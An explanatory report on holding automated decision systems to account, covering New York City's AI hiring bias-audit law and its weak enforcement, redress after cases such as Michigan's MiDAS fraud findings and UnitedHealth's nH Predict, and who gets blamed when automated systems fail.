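In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to Wright and colleagues. Its Local Law 144 covers "automated employment decision tools", software that employers use to help them assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. This includes tools that only screen applicants at an early stage.

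Before using such a tool, an employer must make sure an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days in advance. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires employers' notice to candidates to explain how to request another selection process if one is available, but does not require employers to offer one. Each violation can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 per day.

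New York City's rule excludes auditors who helped to build or use the tool, who work for the employer or the vendor, or who have a direct financial interest in either. However, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection does not approve auditors. Its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that a vendor may arrange an audit of its own product, so an audit that counts as "independent" under the law is usually a commissioned one.

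The law also leaves much of the method to the auditor. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) note that the rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, and Wright and colleagues note that these employers and their auditors typically have no direct access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

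### How the audit measures bias

The main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
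| Men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.50 ÷ 0.50 = 1.0 |
| Women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8 |

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and, according to the department's guidance, requires no specific action after a bad result. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but a different city agency, the Commission on Human Rights, handles complaints under the city's own anti-discrimination laws.

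Auditors must calculate the ratio for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them, but they don't have to calculate it for age or disability. The combinations can reveal differences that don't show up in broad categories. In one of the department's worked examples, the ratio is 0.979 for women as a whole but only 0.789 for Native American women. The tool selected seven of the 17 Native American women who applied, and selecting one more would have raised their ratio to about 0.90.

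Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data, because figures for small groups are unstable. They must still report the group's size and selection rate. The exception is statistically sensible, but it means the smallest minorities often have no published ratio.

When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss the part of the scale that matters to applicants. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top tenth might still see almost no women.

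Missing data can also make the impact ratio misleading. Suppose that 20 more people applied in the example above without stating their sex, and that all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it selected them all, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.0. The published figure would be 0.8 in both cases, so readers could not tell from it whether there was a serious disparity or none. Auditors have to report how many people they left out, but the department does not let them infer applicants' sex or race to fill the gaps.

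### How human discretion takes a tool outside the law

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The department's rule recognises three ways of using a score, ranking or other simple output that meet this test:

- the employer relies on the output alone
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion that a person or other evidence had supported

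Suppose two employers buy the same software to help choose whom to interview. One gives the software's score 40 per cent of the weight, and 30 per cent each to a written test and a recruiter's opinion. The other gives all three equal weight. Only the first employer needs an audit, although the software may be equally biased in both companies.

The law firm Fisher Phillips tells employers that they can properly say the law does not cover them if human managers play the predominant role in decisions. It also describes proposed state bills that would close this loophole. Article 22 of the GDPR creates a similar incentive, but there an employer would have to claim that a person makes the whole decision. Here it only has to decide that the software's output is not the most important factor.

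After comments from employers, software developers and campaigners, the department narrowed its original definition to give the law "greater focus". There is a reasonable case for some limit, since few people would want an annual audit of a tool that barely affects anyone's chances. But the employer decides for itself whether the limit applies, and the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision. A recruiter who says a score is one factor among several may follow it nearly every time, and the employer's written policy would not show this.

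### What employers published

Between October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job applicant might. After checking the results and contacting employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The researchers could not conclude that the remaining employers had broken the law, because an employer without a published audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have hidden a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. Of the 26 employers that replied to their questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

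The sample was collected only months after enforcement began and came mostly from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ for other employers or at a later date. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent by email. Their difficulty finding documents is still informative, because the law relies on applicants to find and use them.

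Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule, and several said that clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. A lawyer might well advise against publishing, because a poor ratio could help an applicant sue for discrimination, while the city was unlikely to notice a missing report.

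Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits, which employers, vendors and auditors had published in 44 reports by November 2024. In 53 per cent of these audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. An audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one is enough to include it in that 53 per cent, so the result is less contradictory than it looks. All the low ratios were in comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

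Eighty-three per cent of the audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues applied the calculation described above and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, which they acknowledge is unlikely. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones.

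Other reports revealed little about real hiring. Auditors may use invented "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and 16 per cent of the reports used such data. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. An audit of random scores can't show how a tool treats people, because the tool didn't produce them.

Employers may also share an audit that pools data from several users of the same software. Gerchick and colleagues found companies that appeared to have published identical results for tools from the vendor HireVue, and could not tell how much of the data came from each employer. Pooling is legal and gives auditors larger samples, but the combined results could hide how one company's unusually high pass mark affects its applicants.

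### The State Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reported on how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller called the department's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Hoodline (2026) reports that the department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in that period. To find out why, the auditors called the city's 311 helpline and posed as people with a complaint. Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

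The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the department's work. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving matters such as the independence of the bias auditors, the data and how companies had published the results.

The 17 are potential violations, and a stricter reading of the rules may explain part of the gap. But the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help, so its single finding deserves less confidence. Both reviews also began with companies that had published something, so neither could show how many employers should have published an audit and hadn't.

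In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing among other things to handle complaints better and to consult technical experts. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to research why so few people complain, to develop ways of finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations already identified. Their firm sells bias audits, so it has an interest in stronger enforcement.

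Those refusals weaken the department's claim about compliance. Few applicants know that software ranked them, let alone whether the employer gave the ranking more weight than an interview. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers are obeying the law, and the department turned down work that could have produced better evidence.

### What has changed since

By May 2026, a bill before the New York City Council proposed an AI watchdog office with its own complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The council has passed Local Law 25 of 2026, which orders a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees (New York City Council, *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report*, 2026).

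The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It also has more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement, with algorithmic decisions as one of several priorities, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. Better investigators could find more violations among employers the law covers, but they would still have to apply the same definition.

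The city has been slow to act on another of the Comptroller's audits. In August 2026 the Comptroller reported that New York had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on how city government should use AI (McDonough, 2026, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*). The Comptroller can embarrass the city by checking again, but three years is a long time to wait for a correction.

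*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) describes different approaches in other states. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices to applicants instead of bias audits. Courts there may consider an employer's tests for bias when they hear a discrimination claim. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require an audit to measure that effect. New York City's law requires bias audits but sets no standard for the results.

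### Whether audits give false assurance

Some researchers warn of "audit washing", in which an organisation uses a weak audit to make a questionable system look safe. Gerchick and colleagues found several examples in New York. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

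Some news outlets added to the confusion by reporting, when the law took effect, that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist". The law does not require such proof, and an applicant who believed these reports might have had less reason to question a rejection.

Publishing a flawed audit can still be useful because critics can examine its figures. Gerchick and colleagues could estimate the effect of missing data only because auditors had to report it. Before the law, vendors and employers would have kept most of these figures to themselves. But publication helps only when a critic has the skill and time to recalculate the results. The researchers spent hundreds of hours doing this, and job applicants can't be expected to do the same.

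Another reply is that better rules could fix many of the faults. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to the enforcement agency, which would keep them in a public archive. Employers would have to preserve old audits and use a standard format, and auditors would examine more groups. Some audit firms also want changes. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on their experience at the audit firm Eticas to identify problems with data reliability and with which groups the law includes. An archive would make audits easier to find and compare, but it would not reveal an employer that had wrongly decided it did not need an audit.

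The Comptroller's work is probably the best evidence that audits can also remove false assurance. The department's own review had suggested that almost all of the 32 companies were complying. The Comptroller's auditors, whom the department had neither chosen nor paid, went back to the same companies, tested the helpline themselves and published what they found. They could not make the department accept every recommendation, but the public now knows which ones it refused.

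Even a sound audit can mislead people if someone overstates its conclusion. Suppose an auditor finds that the benefits agency's model flags immigrants and citizens at the same rate, and the agency announces that an independent audit has cleared its fraud system. The finding could be accurate even while caseworkers uphold 3,600 wrong accusations a year, because the auditor never checked whether the flags were right. Anyone who reads the announcement should ask for the full report and check what the auditor did not test.

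## Checking whether affected people can obtain redress

An auditor can estimate that the benefits agency upholds 3,600 wrong flags a year, but this doesn't restore anyone's payment. Unless the agency corrects the errors itself, each wronged person has to get their own decision changed.

### The steps a wronged person must get through

| Step | What to look for | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
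| Learn of the decision | A letter to a current address, and a second attempt if nobody replies | The notice sits in an online account that the claimant no longer uses |
| Learn that a system was involved | A plain statement in the letter | The letter mentions only "a review of your claim" |
| Get reasons | The facts that counted against this person | "Our records show a discrepancy" |
| Find a body that can change the result | Its independence, powers and deadline | It can only recommend, or the deadline has passed |
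| Bear the cost and delay | Free help, typical waiting time, and whether payments continue during an appeal | The claimant runs out of money before the hearing |
| Receive correction and compensation | A refund, a corrected record and payment for further losses | The payment resumes but the fraud record remains |

A person has to get through every step to obtain redress, so moderate dropout at each one leaves few people at the end. If half of the wrongly accused drop out at each of the first four steps, only about 6 per cent reach a body that can help them. An outsider can test the route by taking a few cases that claimants eventually won and noting the date of each step.

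Internal review, in which the same organisation reconsiders its decision, is quick and usually free. But the second official may use the same database, work to the same targets and see the first official's conclusion before starting. The GDPR's right to human intervention is a right to internal review, because the person who intervenes acts for the organisation responsible for the decision. A court or independent tribunal can demand the organisation's evidence and overrule its decision. Anyone checking an "appeal" process should ask whether someone outside the organisation can decide the case, and whether the deadline for an outside appeal keeps running during the internal review.

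Most appeals concern a decision about one person. In a collective claim, such as an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. They can share the cost of lawyers and experts and challenge a method that produced thousands of decisions. However, such cases often take years.

### What explanation a person can demand

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment had rated her a poor risk. The customer, whom the courts call CK, asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, for an explanation. The data protection authority ordered the company to provide one. The company challenged the order, citing trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

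The company then gave CK no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the company had already explained enough. Yet the information CK had received suggested that her credit was very good. She sued again, and the Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR required.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU recognised a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision worked and why it produced its result. The organisation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the calculation meets this standard.

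The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. The benefits agency could tell the claimant with the outdated job record that the model would not have flagged her if the database had shown her as unemployed. She would then know to send proof that the job had ended.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes research on "recourse" that uses explanations of this type to show people what they would have to change to get a better result. This suits a loan applicant who can pay off a debt and reapply, but a wrongly accused claimant has nothing to change and needs to know which recorded fact is false.

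An organisation that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The ruling covers decisions that count as solely automated, a category that the SCHUFA judgment extended to scores that others rely on heavily. Article 86 of the AI Act provides a separate right to an explanation when a person makes the final decision. But more than five years after CK won an enforceable order, she was still in court over what the company had to tell her.

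An organisation may also be unable to explain a decision because it did not keep the evidence. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but not the model version or thresholds behind a particular result. A regulator could check for this by choosing a decision from a year ago and asking the benefits agency to reconstruct it.

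### How Michigan's MiDAS accused people of fraud

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) processed unemployment insurance claims for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency. It compared claimants' reports with other records, including employers' records, and treated certain mismatches as fraud. Government Technology reports that MiDAS operated without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015 and judged cases dating back to 2007.

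One claimant, Martin, worked part-time while receiving benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but the state wanted weekly figures, so she divided each payment in half. The employer reported what she had actually earned each week, and the numbers didn't match. According to Northern Express (2025), MiDAS classified this as fraud without human review. She needed a year and a half to clear herself, and only learned the details of the accusation at the very end.

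The agency made a similar averaging mistake on a large scale. Suppose someone earns $6,000 in January, loses the job and claims benefits in February and March. If the agency spreads those wages over the quarter's 13 weeks, the person appears to have earned about $460 a week while claiming. In a later review, averaged quarterly wages featured in 72 per cent of the findings that the agency reversed. Income averaging also produced false debts in Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme, which led to collective settlements.

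In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit against contractors and officials, a federal appeals court described what the claimants said happened after a mismatch. MiDAS sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online benefits account. Many people had stopped receiving benefits and no longer checked their accounts. If they did not answer within ten days, the system found them guilty of fraud by default.

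In April 2016, Michigan's state auditor also found that the agency had not given accused people adequate notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time (Open Minds, *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017). They had a right of appeal, but the inadequate notice stopped them at the first step in the table.

The state demanded repayment of the benefits and could add a fine of up to four times the disputed amount. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) describes these fines as automatic. The state also seized wages and tax refunds to collect the money, so some people paid before they could contest the accusation.

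### What the state found when it checked

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud in under two years, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The agency then re-examined 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of these were not fraudulent. After Representative Sander Levin called for a review of the rest, the agency began checking about 28,000 cases that the computer had identified but staff had also handled in some way.

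The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published interim results for that second group in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

| | Computer decided alone | Staff had some involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Cases reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Fraud findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The error rate was about half as high where staff took part, though almost half of the accusations in those cases were still wrong. The comparison can't show that staff involvement caused the difference, because staff may have dealt with different kinds of cases and the interim results cover only about half of the cases they took part in. The description "some level of staff involvement" also gives little indication of how much time, information or authority they had.

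This review was a second look by the same organisation. It came late, but people did not have to ask for it, which was a great advantage over appeals. The governor's office had argued that state law barred reopening cases more than a year old. Levin replied that, according to the US Department of Labor, this limit did not apply if the state had broken federal rules (Michigan Public, 2016).

The state said people had reviewed every automatic fraud flag since August 2015, but John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, a legal advocacy group, said the state was still deciding cases automatically. A log of what reviewers had opened and changed could have helped settle the dispute.

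The problem was already visible in appeals. According to Open Minds, a February 2016 review by the state auditor found that appeals had confirmed fraud in only 8 per cent of cases. The agency's broader review later produced almost the same result.

### How long compensation took in Michigan

Claimants sued the agency in 2015 in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. A separate federal lawsuit ended in early 2017 with an agreement that barred the agency from resuming automatic fraud decisions, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agreement protected future claimants, but the state continued to fight *Bauserman*.

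Michigan Public (2022) reports that Dana Nessel called the agency's conduct an "egregious act" while campaigning for attorney general in 2018, then took the state's case to the Michigan Supreme Court once in office. In the summer of 2022, the court ruled that the claimants could receive monetary compensation. That October, the two sides announced a $20 million settlement, described in the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

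A judge gave the settlement preliminary approval in January 2023. Final approval followed on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). That was more than ten years after MiDAS began deciding cases.

*Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that the class of about 3,000 people would receive more than the state had taken from them. The average payment is under $7,000 before legal fees, which may do little for someone who spent years without that money. The class was also much smaller than the group of roughly 21,000 people whose cases the state's first review overturned, though the others may have received refunds without suing. The Dutch government, by contrast, promised a minimum sum to every parent it recognised as a victim of the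 childcare benefits scandal.

In May 2025 a judge approved a $55 million settlement between the agency and more than 23,000 later claimants, who had filed for benefits since March 2020, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michiganders benefit from UIA reforms inspired by pandemic-era lawsuit* (2025). While that case was pending, a court order paused the collection of certain overpayments. Such a pause matters because it lets people argue their case without first losing the money. The agency also promised clearer instructions and better technology.

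### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

In Michigan, many people missed the deadline for an appeal that could have helped them. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth alleges that winning an appeal helped only briefly. The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to standard Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65.

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after a serious illness or injury by comparing them with similar past patients. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) describes Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped covering his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

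Patients and relatives sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from the program's estimates. They also allege that when patients appealed, more than 90 per cent of claim denials and more than 80 per cent of refusals of advance approval were reversed, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, says internal documents set a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimates.

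UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. In the *Amended Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), a filing by both sides, the company says that "physician medical directors, not AI" made the decisions. Its sister company Optum describes the program as a support tool that helps families and care providers plan a patient's recovery, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

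Medicare patients have four levels of appeal, beginning with an independent organisation that reviews the denial. They must normally finish all four before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. The plaintiffs allege that whenever a patient won an appeal, UnitedHealth soon issued another denial. They say it also paid the few claims that came close to a final ruling, so that no case became ready for court.

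In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) accepts their allegations as true only for this early decision. On that assumption, the appeals process was futile, and patients who went without care suffered harm that a later payment could not repair.

The judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind them. The two remaining claims are for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions, and these claims can proceed because the court only has to decide whether the company kept that promise. So UnitedHealth might win by proving that doctors really made the decisions, even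 if many of those decisions were medically wrong.

The lawsuit has given the patients access to evidence that an ordinary appeal would not have. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents dating back to January 2017, including its policies for these claims and its analyses of nH Predict. The court refused the patients' request for the program's source code, Becker's Hospital Review reported. The same report cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

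The two sides also disagree about what the patients lost. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) presents one theory, that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review they had paid for. On 1 September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

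The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent a wider class and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. Those dates may change, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that the September hearing ended with an instruction to propose new deadlines. No court has yet decided who or what made the coverage decisions.

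### Why a low appeal rate is poor evidence of accuracy

At the benefits agency, 5 per cent of the 3,600 wrongly accused claimants appeal, which is 180 people. Of these, 80 per cent win, so 144 recover their payments, leaving 3,456 errors uncorrected. The agency could truthfully announce that appeals overturn fewer than 1 per cent of the 16,900 flags its caseworkers uphold, even though 21 per cent of those flags are wrong.

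Making the appeal body more accurate would help only slightly. If all 180 people who appealed won, 36 more people would recover their payments. If three times as many people appealed and the success rate stayed at 80 per cent, 288 more people would recover theirs. The agency should therefore look first at its letters, deadlines and support for claimants.

Some people don't appeal a wrong decision because they never see the notice or assume the agency knows something they don't. Others are too ill, fear a worse outcome, or would spend more on an appeal than they could recover. A patient whose insurer stops covering a nursing home must either pay for the bed or give it up while the appeal continues. Some people don't appeal because the decision was right, so the appeal rate alone doesn't show how many wrong decisions went unchallenged.

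A high success rate on appeal is also easy to misread. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of these denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. If the appeal decisions were correct, at least about 10 per cent of all denials were wrong. If every unchallenged denial was also wrong, the figure would be nearly 98 per cent. The appeal figures can't show where the true rate lies between the two.

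The range is even wider for the allegations about nH Predict. Out of 10,000 denials, an appeal rate of 0.2 per cent would produce 20 appeals, and about 18 would succeed. News reports and social media posts that give the program a "90 per cent error rate" treat those 20 patients as typical of the other 9,980, although people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But UnitedHealth can't assume the unchallenged denials were correct either.

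In Michigan, the success rate on appeal was very close to the error rate among all automated cases. That won't always happen, but a high success rate is a good reason to recheck a random sample of decisions that nobody challenged.

An organisation can also use each successful appeal to find similar errors. If the benefits agency loses a case because of an outdated job record, it can find every other claimant whose flag depended on the same database and correct those decisions without waiting for an appeal. An outsider should ask how often the agency has done this. Michigan's later review suggests that such a search could have been useful there, since most of the reversals in the staff-handled cases involved the same averaging method.

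### Whether people should have a right to a human decision

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the American law professor Aziz Huq found no general justification for a right to have a human make a decision instead of a machine, which some people consider the best protection against wrong automated decisions. He considered whether human decisions are more accurate, give people more of a say, or are better reasoned, and whether machine decisions cause wider harm to society. In many settings, he would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

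Huq's position has some support from Michigan, where nearly half of the reviewed fraud findings that involved staff were wrong, and from the experiments in which adding a person to a more accurate AI system made its results worse. Human decisions also take time, so an agency that must assign a person to every routine case may have fewer people left to investigate the difficult ones.

However, calibration gives an individual only limited protection. In statistics, a fraud model is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of the claims it rates as 70 per cent likely to be fraudulent are fraudulent. The benefits agency's model might meet that standard, since 14,000 of its 20,000 flags are correct, but it would still flag 6,000 honest people a year. A claimant who has only their own letter can't measure calibration, so a regulator or auditor would have to enforce the right for them.

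Defenders of human judgement also have reasons that don't depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves, which a machine can't be. Ji focuses on the person affected rather than the official, and asks whether that person still has room to understand and question the decision. A good appeal could give a claimant that room even after an automated decision, and a human decision doesn't guarantee it.

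The case for involving a human is stronger on appeal than at the first decision. By then the claimant can point to a specific mistake and offer evidence that the system never had, such as a payslip or an explanation of how she calculated her weekly pay. An independent person with the power to change the result can examine that evidence without starting from the agency's conclusion. But the claimant still has to request an appeal, and at the benefits agency 3,420 of the 3,600 wrongly accused people never do.

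## Finding out who answers when things go wrong

A claimant who wins an appeal against the benefits agency gets her payment back, but the appeal body usually has no reason to ask who caused the mistake. The caseworker approved the fraud model's flag, so the caseworker is the easiest person to blame if the case becomes a scandal. But other people bought the model, decided how suspicious a claim had to look to be flagged, and hired the reviewers. An outsider can list everyone who contributed to the failure and check which of them faced consequences.

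### How to trace responsibility

| Question | Answer at the benefits agency | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the system? | The director, who signed the contract | Tender documents and the contract |
| Who set its thresholds? | The head of fraud, who picked the score at which the model flags a claim | Settings records and minutes |
| Who staffed the review? | The operations manager, who decided how many caseworkers to employ | Budgets and workload targets |
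| Who saw the warnings? | A legal adviser, who knew that claimants were winning 80 per cent of appeals | Emails, audit reports and appeal results |
| Who could have stopped it? | The director and the minister | Briefings and rules on who may decide what |
| Who faced consequences? | One caseworker, whom the agency dismissed | Disciplinary records and court judgments |

The dismissed caseworker does not appear in any of the first five rows. Caseworkers at the agency uphold 3,600 wrong flags a year. If six of them share the work equally, each upholds about 600, and a replacement with the same workload and information would probably uphold about as many. Safety specialists call this the substitution test. They ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have made the same mistake and, if so, look for the cause in how the organisation designed the job.

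The row on warnings is often the hardest to fill in. An investigator needs to know who received each warning, when, and what they did next, because ignoring a known problem is worse than failing to notice it. Senior people can protect themselves by making sure nobody tells them about problems. If staff avoid putting bad news in writing, an investigator may never prove what their superiors knew.

### The moral crumple zone

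*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the operator of a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash. After a failure, the nearest human takes the moral and legal blame despite having had little control over what happened. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the operator's expense.

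One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on "human error". But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred the level from another tank and were misled. Managers had also known for weeks that a pipe kept clogging but had kept the reactor running.

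The rules for approving a technology can make this outcome almost automatic. Elish explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then failed to recover the aircraft, the autopilot had still met its standard, and only the pilot was left to blame. The provider of the benefits agency's fraud model could make a similar argument by pointing to the override button on the caseworker's screen.

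Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish notes that those accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones, where an operator is blamed for a failure they had little control over, to form mostly soon after a highly publicised accident. That is a good reason to distrust the first explanation an organisation gives.

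### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was at the wheel as safety operator. Her job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Within days, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charges against the operator.

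The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reached its final conclusions in November 2019. It found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

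The board also found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly, and doing too little to counter the complacency that develops when people watch a machine that usually works. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving and, to avoid unnecessary stops, had made that software wait a second before braking hard. Some months earlier, it had gone from two operators per car to one. The cars had cameras, but managers rarely checked whether operators were paying attention.

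Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The people who had removed the second operator and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking faced no criminal charges.

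### The arrest of Robert Williams

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, for a watch theft he had not committed. A Michigan State Police analyst had run a blurry image from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which returned his old driving licence photograph as a possible match. The analyst's report included a warning that the match was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

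A Detroit detective put the photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft. She picked Williams. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved the arrest warrant, and Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Five people took part in the decision, but all their evidence came from the same blurry video.

Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy detective work rather than the technology. But he also said publicly that year that the software, used alone, would misidentify people about 96 per cent of the time. A manager at DataWorks Plus, which supplied the software, told The New York Times that the company did not formally measure the accuracy or bias of the recognition systems it obtained from other firms. The police department had no detailed policy on facial recognition until September 2019, several months after the search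 that led to Williams.

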